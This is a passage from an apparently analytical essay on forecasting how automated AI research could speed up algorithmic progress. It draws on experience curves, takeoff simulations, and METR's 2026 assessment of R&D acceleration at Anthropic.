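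This would mislead an analyst who calculates efficiency in the usual way, as C divided by T. In this model that ratio equals min(A, T), so whenever A is above T, the analyst is really measuring training compute. The curve could look like a steady return to research for years, then go flat as soon as training runs stopped growing, even while researchers kept inventing better methods that nobody could use.

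Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have produced methods for large runs because they expected large runs. Companies had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed stock of chips, and they couldn't test methods meant for chips they didn't have. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for better ways to use small runs, as many academic groups already do.

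The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this reply, since its contributors made large gains while the model's scale and the hardware stayed nearly fixed. But many of the early gains came from techniques developed elsewhere, some of them for larger models. Even if redirecting research works, its return could differ from the historical r, which mostly measures success at a different task.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

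AI systems are likely to help more with some parts of training a model than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an answer takes few resources, such as when making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new architectures, where a convincing test can require a large training run.

Suppose that training requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is given by

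1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so each process uses half the compute and A is 1. Suppose AI systems then double A₂ every three months but do not improve A₁.

| Months | A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain over the last three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 9 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 12 | 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

Efficiency can never quite double, although extending the first quarter's pace would suggest that it triples within the year. By the twelfth month, the automated process uses only 6% of the compute, so improving it further saves almost nothing. Progress picks up again only if AI systems start improving the other process too.

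A process can also have its own limit on improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, the best possible rewrite makes it twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. A forecaster therefore needs to know which improvements produced a recent acceleration before extending it, because gains from faster chip programs will end sooner than gains from better learning methods.

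The same problem arises when AI systems can do only some of the tasks in research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the effect of AI on any research field to the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything else back. In Tadepalli's model, human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI labour is unlimited and covers a share α of the tasks, research output relative to an all-human team can reach at most

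(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises output by at most 5.9-fold, while automating nine-tenths raises it by up to 370-fold. Cheaper AI labour alone therefore runs into a ceiling, which rises only as AI systems learn to do more of the tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that this ceiling doubles 3.45 times with each doubling of cumulative research (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the supply of AI labour doubles only 1.07 times. The ceiling grew more slowly than the labour supply in only a fifth of Tadepalli's simulations, so tasks that need people are probably not the tightest limit. That result assumes task lengths are distributed so that longer time horizons keep removing a steady proportion of the tasks left to people. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

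Work with data may be one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay about forecasts of an intelligence explosion, argues that AI systems are good at improving narrow signals such as training loss, while much of AI research is looking through messy data and following hunches. This argument has been weakened by later studies, cited by Chan and colleagues, in which AI systems predicted better than people in some settings which research ideas would work or which next step was worth taking. Chan and colleagues still think data could slow progress, especially in fields such as biology where feedback comes from slow or expensive experiments. In AI research, an agent can often make a change and measure the result itself.

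### Gains that agents use up quickly

Agents can also run out of improvements within their ability, even when many others remain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, though slowly. An AI agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If a share q of the apples is within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

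q · e^(−f_H·x_H − f_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−f_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and f_H and f_A are the rates at which they find apples. Both work on the low apples in the first term, but only people work on the high ones in the second.

Before an agent is used, each extra dollar spent on people removes the same proportion of the remaining apples. If q is 0.3, an agent with an unlimited budget then removes 30% of what is left and stops. When people resume, they remove the same proportion per dollar as before. On a logarithmic chart of remaining apples against human spending, the agent shifts the line down without changing its slope. A second copy of the agent adds nothing, because the first has already picked every apple it could reach.

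If the agent finds apples ten times as fast as people for the same money, a sensible company would use it alone until it has picked about three-quarters of the apples within its reach, then switch to people, who from that point find more apples for the money. The agent's share of the progress would then cost a little over half what it would have cost in human labour. The company gets this saving only once for each new agent.

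The model matches much of what agents had done by early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, found about 20 that helped, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two of the AI-assisted records each cut training time by about 1%, while the Muon optimiser, which people invented, cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty judged that the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem about as far as a week to a month of professional work would.

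In Prime Intellect's trial, newer agents came closer to the human record. The models started from a 3,290-step baseline, and the human record was 2,600. Using the same software, Kimi K2.7 closed 7% of that gap and its successor, Kimi K3, closed 46%. Fable 5 closed 82%. None of them invented a fundamentally new method, but a single new release could clearly let an agent close several times as much of the gap.

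If new models come out often, a series of one-time gains would look like a faster trend. The slope of an experience curve fitted to total spending would then depend partly on how often models were released. According to Cunningham and Shetty, agents can keep progress going without people only if doubling an agent's time horizon yields enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond the reach of today's agents, which nobody has measured.

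### The time that training takes

Even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for a training run to finish, and Chan and colleagues note that such runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI researchers needed a three-month run, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its existing systems came up with ideas.

A limit on the number of generations is not a limit on progress, because each generation could still be a bigger advance than the last. Better training methods also let the developer choose between shorter training runs and bigger advances per generation. If efficiency improves eightfold and the number of chips stays the same, the company could train a model as good as the old one in 11 days instead of three months, or spend three months on a model with eight times the effective compute. A one-month run would give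 about 2.7 times the effective compute.

Companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, or make it cheaper to run so they can use more copies as AI researchers. Neither method requires another long training run. How far these methods can go is unclear, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes limit progress.

For an experience curve, training time mostly acts as a delay. The same amount of research could still improve methods by as much, so r need not change. But the improvement takes longer to add to research effort, so a forecast that assumes each day's progress adds to the next day's research will overestimate the pace.

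### A head start or a steeper curve

The reasons so far all suggest a lower return or a slower response than the historical curve implies. But AI researchers could also learn more from experience than people do, which would make the return higher or the response faster. In a discussion of Forethought's work on how quickly AI-run factories could multiply robots, participants disagreed about how this would affect Wright's law.

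One view is that a better learner gains once and then follows the same curve. Suppose that AI learns ten times as much as people from each unit made. Once most of the experience is its own, its effective experience is about 10X instead of X, and

C = C₁ · (10X)^(−b) = 10^(−b) · C₁ · X^(−b)

With a learning rate of 20%, cost is 52% lower at every level of production. The new line is parallel to the old one because each doubling of production still cuts cost by 20%.

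The opposing view is that AI would have a larger exponent, so each doubling of experience would bring a bigger fall than it does for people. This implies that AI's advantage grows without limit. If AI had a learning rate of 30% and people 20%, a 1,000-fold increase in AI's experience would equal a 62,000-fold increase in human experience. Those who expect only a one-time gain ask why the ratio should keep growing. Those who expect a steeper curve reply that it grows whenever one learner gets stuck. For example, children building robots might never produce one that worked, however many they tried, while engineers who understand the physics of a bridge can get it right the first time. But this example also fits a single curve on which weaker learners reach a plateau and stronger ones keep improving.

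Whether the slope holds for AI depends partly on why experience curves exist. If each improvement takes more work than the last because the technology gets more complicated, AI should face the same slope even if it learns better than people do. If people get worse at handling the complexity and AI systems don't, the slope could be steeper for AI. In the Jones equation, a one-time gain raises the constant θ, while a lasting change requires a different λ or β.

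It would take a while to tell the two cases apart. In the next table, AI takes over a factory whose experience all came from people. Cost starts at 100, and people had been cutting it by 20% per doubling of experience. In the middle column, AI learns ten times as much per new unit but has the same exponent. In the last column, it cuts cost by a steady 30% per doubling.

| Doublings since AI took over | Cost with a one-time gain | Cost with a steeper curve |
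|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 70 |
| 2 | 33 | 49 |
| 3 | 25 | 34 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |

The one-time gain looks like the steeper curve at first. Cost falls 54% in the first doubling because new experience counts for ten times as much as old. The fall then shrinks to 28%, 23% and eventually 20% per doubling. The steeper curve reaches a lower cost only in the sixth doubling. An analyst who fitted a line to the first two or three doublings after automation could mistake the one-time gain for a permanent change in slope and forecast far too much progress.

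Prime Intellect's results allow a rough check of whether the slope holds in research itself. The next table shows how much the number of training steps fell with each doubling of working time beyond the first 24 hours. It uses the best run from each of five models, starting from the record that run had reached at 24 hours.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Working time (days) | Fall per doubling of time |
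|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 3.2% |

Fable 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day, but each later doubling of time brought them almost the same proportional gain. Fable 5's lead is therefore closer to a head start than to a steeper curve. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern less well, and the evidence is thin, since each row is a single run that Prime Intellect had chosen to continue because it looked promising. Working time is also only a rough measure of experience.

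Manufacturing records could provide a better test. An analyst would need cost and output data from several firms making the same product, and would estimate a separate starting level and slope for each. The lines should be parallel if skilled firms merely start with lower costs, but should keep spreading apart if skill changes how much firms gain from each doubling of cumulative output. The analyst would have to allow for differences in equipment and for firms copying one another, which brings their costs back together. Factories that changed owners or replaced their methods would be especially useful, provided the records continued for at least six doublings afterwards.

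A short record makes it hard to tell a lasting change of slope from a temporary one. Space launch costs have fallen more with each doubling of payload since the Cold War, but there have been few doublings in that time. New companies with better methods would produce the same pattern for a while even if they later returned to the old learning rate.

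## Turning the curve into a forecast of takeoff speed

To put dates on the fitted curve, a forecaster has to predict research effort and algorithmic efficiency together, because once AI systems do all the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more of it.

### Closing the loop

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort R rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A. (This treats cheaper training and cheaper running as the same thing.) Suppose also that λ = 1, so that Wright's law holds exactly. Cumulative effort S then grows at the rate

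dS/dt = R, which is proportional to A, and therefore to S^r

To see how the pace changes, compare two successive doublings of efficiency. Since S is proportional to A^(1/r), the second doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the first. But the AI workforce is twice as productive throughout the second doubling, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is exactly 1, the extra difficulty and the extra productivity cancel, and every doubling takes the same time. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

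The next table shows how long it takes to make software 64 times as efficient (six doublings). The first doubling takes three months in every row except the last, where efficiency keeps tripling every year.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Sixth doubling (months) | All six doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 18 |
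| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Time trend | 1 | 7.6 | 45 |

Even with r at 0.8, where progress slows down, software completes six doublings well before it would on the time trend, because it starts faster. Efficiency doubles every 7.6 months on the time trend, so a first doubling of three months assumes that automation immediately makes progress 2.5 times as fast. At r = 1, this initial speedup accounts for the whole difference between 18 months for six doublings and 45 months on the time trend. Without the speedup, six doublings would take 35 months at r = 1.2.

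Crowding among researchers (λ below 1) makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5, six doublings take 23 months at r = 0.8 and 12 months at r = 2, compared with 29 and 9 months if λ is 1.

Holding experiment compute fixed would slow the loop much more. The formula still works if r is the return to adding labour alone and λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research effort. With a weight of one-third and a return of 0.3 (the starting value suggested earlier for this case), the first three doublings take 3, 5 and 9 months. The third is slower than the old time trend, and all six take eight and a half years in total.

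### Rounds of research

When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Efficiency becomes infinite after 10.2 months at r = 2 and after 27.5 months at r = 1.2. Software would run into some limit before then, but the equation can still be useful.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the prediction of infinite capability in finite time also depends on treating improvement as continuous. Each round of improvement, including any training run, takes what Ord calls the generation time. If this time has a minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any date, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

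For example, suppose r is 2 and the AI researchers receive each batch of improvements only at the end of a three-month round. Software would be 1.7 times as efficient as at the start after one round, then 3.2, 7.4, 24 and 140 times as efficient after the next four. It would pass the 64-fold mark after about 13 months, compared with nine in the continuous version. At 10.2 months, when efficiency in the continuous version becomes infinite, efficiency with three-month rounds would have risen roughly tenfold.

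A falling doubling time doesn't by itself show that the generation time is falling. If successive three-month rounds improve software 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, the doubling time drops from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, but there are still only four rounds a year. True runaway growth requires the rounds to keep getting shorter quickly enough. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff that Ord describes, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, then one year, then six months, and so on, because they run on the faster machines they have just designed. All the doublings together take four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening a real generation time towards zero.

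Ord's second reservation is that progress could be faster than the equation implies. The equation models efficiency, so it describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers, which Ord calls an efficiency explosion or labour explosion. A company could also use its AI researchers to build more intelligent ones, and would presumably do so where that helped more. In this respect, the equation gives something like a lower bound on the pace of progress.

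### How uncertain the forecast becomes

The error formula that Lafond and colleagues derived for experience curves shows how much precision a forecaster loses when effort jumps. Take the earlier example, with yearly shocks of K = 0.1, five yearly changes of past data and a five-year horizon. Suppose that log experience grew steadily in the past and then starts growing ten times as fast. The fraction in the formula becomes 10², or 100, and

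error variance = 0.01 × (5 + 5 × 100) = 5.05

The standard deviation is 2.25 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 9.5 in cost, compared with 1.37 when growth was unchanged. The factor rises to about 13 if shocks persist from year to year as strongly as Lafond and colleagues found on average.

If the natural logarithm of cost had been falling by 0.1 a year, the curve would predict a 148-fold fall over the five forecast years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 16-fold to 1,400-fold. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty in the slope, because the forecaster estimated it from five years of growth in experience and then applied it to the equivalent of 50 years of growth.

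More data of the same kind would barely help. The forecaster would need 500 years of steady growth to bring the factor back down to 1.37. A record in which growth varied as much as its own average would help more than a few extra years of data, but would still leave a factor of 4.9.

The forecast is much better over short periods. In the first six months after the jump, experience grows only as much as it did in the previous five years, and the factor is just 1.26. A forecaster could therefore have some confidence in the curve for the first months of automated research, but very little for later years.

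Even the factor of 9.5 assumes that the forecaster knows future experience exactly and that the whole slope is causal, and neither is true for automated research. When better software adds to research effort, an error in r also causes an error in predicted effort, and the two compound. In the loop with a first doubling of three months, efficiency after nine months is 6 times its starting level at r = 0.8 and 68 times at r = 2. After ten months, it is 7 times and about 1,800 times its starting level. Published estimates of r for AI software easily cover both values.

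Tadepalli asks only whether progress would keep accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human workforce. That requires the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by tasks that still need people to both more than double with each doubling of cumulative research. The labour supply grew fast enough in 56% of simulations, the ceiling in 85%, and both in 49%.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that forecasters should measure the rate of efficiency growth. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

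### A simulation of full automation

Davidson and Houlden estimate takeoff speed in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Software improves in doublings, each taking 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λ multiplied by labour's weight.

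A doubling of software here means any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. This includes gains in intelligence, converted into an equivalent number of copies, which partly addresses Ord's second reservation. Davidson and Houlden assume that such a doubling took three months before automation. They then repeatedly draw four inputs at random.

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
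|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold | Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| Return to research labour (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in image recognition, with adjustments |
| Effect of more parallel labour on speed (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | λ of 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.5 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of recent progress | 11 years | Comparison with human learning |

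The economic model behind the initial speed-up treats the number of researchers and their speed separately. With 30 times as many researchers, progress is 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If each researcher also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. This factor is larger because thinking faster doesn't add to the duplication. Together, the two factors give a speed-up of about 15-fold. Estimates from surveys ranged from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may have already made the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives.

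The distance to the limits is the input they trust least. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations and guess that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of 100. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as by learning from better-chosen material.

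As software approaches the limit, r falls linearly to zero. With the median inputs, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. Progress therefore accelerates through less than two years' worth of improvement at recent rates, then slows.

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
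| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden estimate that about half of such progress came from extra computing power, so matching it with software alone requires six years' worth of the usual software gains.

The one-year results depend mainly on the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed at its initial pace, with no feedback, a 6-fold speed-up would fit three years of progress into one, and a 20-fold speed-up would fit ten. In the range that Davidson and Houlden chose, the chances of speed-ups at least that large are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the 57% and 18% in their simulations. Runs in which progress accelerates and runs in which it slows seem to offset each other over a year.

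The feedback matters much more for short bursts. Fitting three years of progress into four months at a constant pace would take an 18-fold speed-up, which has a 21% chance, about half the simulated figure. Ten years in four months would need a 60-fold speed-up, which is outside the range, so that 12% comes entirely from acceleration. A forecaster should therefore study the initial jump to judge whether the year after automation will bring several years of progress, but needs to know r and the distance to the limits to judge whether there will be a few months of extreme change.

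Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. Making the company spend some of its software gains on shorter training runs hardly changed the results. Letting automation build up gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 18% to 32%, but that version also used more favourable values for r and the limits, since it starts with less advanced software.

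Others expect less. Erdil and Barnett, cited by Forethought, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. The survey probabilities allow for full automation not happening by then, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume full automation from the start.

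### Links to hardware and the economy

The design and number of chips would not stay fixed for long, because AI systems already help to design them and companies that earn more from better AI can buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, combines these links in one model. It treats AI software as one sector in a network where research in each sector can speed up research in the others, and it includes the effect of economic growth on investment.

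Cunningham and colleagues describe a method in which the analyst lists everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data, and records how much a 1% rise in each would speed up the growth of every other. These percentages form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. If that eigenvalue exceeds one, progress accelerates without outside help.

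A small example with invented numbers shows why the links matter.

| 1% improvement in | Effect on the speed of software progress | Effect on the speed of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, because a 1% improvement raises its own speed by only 0.7%, which is 0.3 percentage points short of the 1% threshold. Together, they accelerate if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls. Here the links give 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they accelerate, with an eigenvalue of 1.05. If software helped chip design only half as much, the product of the links would be 0.06 and progress would eventually slow.

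A return to software research below 1 therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does affect how fast one could be, because a loop that depends on making more chips also depends on building factories and power stations. In one economic loop, more capable AI can raise output, which pays for larger training runs, which make AI more capable even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and leave them out of their calibration.

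The evidence on these loops is also poor. The full condition needs five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on economic output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop is easier to see inside a single AI company, where better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. But investors have supplied most of the money so far, so spending may follow their expectations more closely than it follows capability.

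### How strong the loop has to be before full automation

A forecaster can also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this threshold self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but leave a precise definition of the explosion to future research.

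The condition multiplies the three steps of the loop:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one logarithmic unit of algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by at least one logarithmic unit. Each point must therefore raise it by at least 1/6.5 of a unit, or about 15%.

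For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4-fold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

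The comparison is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is probably too high. The figure comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it measures help with people's tasks rather than the rise in total research effort, which also depends on experiment compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, a 4-fold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

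The return to research matters just as much. The next table gives the product of the three steps for several values of r, with 1 as the threshold.

| How much the 4-fold gain raises research effort | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the full 4-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| By 1.6-fold, with a labour weight of one-third | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Only the most generous combination passes. At the central estimate of 0.56, a doubling of efficiency produces better AI researchers, which then produce only a little more than half of another doubling. Each round of the loop therefore adds less than the one before, and the total gain stays finite unless people or chips keep adding to it.

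The 9% is also an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen in a straight line from zero, the gain from the latest point would have been about 18%, above the 15% threshold. We therefore can't conclude from an average below that threshold that the loop is still too weak. A forecaster would do better to track the gain from each new model.

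Passing the threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because any of the three steps can weaken later. The effect on the wider world could weaken too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, which tend to involve results that a computer can check. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without AI systems improving any faster at work that is harder to check, such as managing a project or advising a client.

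## Checking the forecasts against the acceleration seen in 2026

The jump in research effort that should separate the two rules began in 2026. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as they had before AI. The most direct evidence on whether progress sped up in response comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records.

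### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, between 12 August and 29 October, a team equal to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay for the work. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the models themselves.

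The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative analyses, such as ones that assumed a different spread of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A forecaster should use this wider range, even though its lower end implies hardly any acceleration.

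The estimate also depends on where the analyst places the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's index, found that growth rose 1.86-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger figure came mostly from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher. METR had scores for newer, unreleased models, and these made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

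When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9-fold estimate is too high.

Taking other evidence into account as well, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. They called this figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it.

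The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems had not yet made highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that they might.

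Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. They include estimates of algorithmic progress, which a test of the experience curve needs most. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but outsiders still have to trust METR for the 80% figure.

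The comparison also depends on when companies disclose their estimates. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version put the central estimate at just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

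### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup using three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates software from chips. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so algorithmic efficiency has to supply all the acceleration in effective compute. If g_T and g_A are the old growth rates of training compute and efficiency, in logarithms, then doubling the total requires efficiency to grow faster than before by a factor of

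[2(g_T + g_A) − g_T] / g_A = 2 + g_T/g_A

This is 3 if efficiency and training compute used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if efficiency grew twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments, which Cotra weights equally in research effort. If experiment compute keeps growing as before, the speed of research is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a 2- to 3-fold increase in speed requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. If labour has a weight of only one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the factor is cubed instead of squared, so the same increase requires 8 to 27 times as much labour.

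In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, but calls this figure very uncertain. It means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people because it avoids crowding.

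Cotra's third step can be made more exact with the Jones equation. Suppose that λ and the return to research are both 1, that efficiency used to triple every year, and that it now grows 2.5 times as fast. After t years at the new pace, research effort has to exceed its old path by a factor of

2.5 × e^(1.5 × 1.10 × t)

The exponential term is the extra efficiency gained so far, which makes further gains harder in the same proportion.

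| Months at the faster pace | Research effort needed, relative to its old path | Labour needed, at a weight of one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 12 | 13 | 170 |

On these assumptions, a tenfold speed-up of researchers could sustain the faster pace for less than two months. Either AI has been driving the acceleration only recently, or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than a return of 1 implies. With a return of 2 and the same pre-acceleration pace, sustaining the faster pace for six months would require 14 times the labour instead of 32. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's central conclusions. This favours the second explanation, but Anthropic redacted the supporting details.

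Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. The 12-fold figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure from the eightfold rise in merged code, and argues that under standard economic models, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive by the second quarter. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain.

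Cotra's tenfold figure can't be used to test the experience curve, because Cotra inferred it from the acceleration by assuming that more effort produces more progress. A test needs a separate measure of effort, and the only public evidence of effort at Anthropic is an emoji poll and a count of code.

### What each rule would have predicted

We can still calculate the predictions for a rise in labour of this size. Suppose that until October 2025 cumulative research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year, making the return to research 1, and that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year. Assume also that AI then multiplies research labour by ten within a year, that labour has a weight of one-half, as in Cotra's calculation, and that the supply of all chips keeps growing as before. The table shows the resulting pace of overall progress as a multiple of the old pace. The compromise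 again treats half of the fitted slope as causal.

| Rule | How AI adds labour | Average pace over the year | Pace at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend | In any way | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half-causal compromise | Steadily, reaching tenfold | 1.1 | 1.2 |
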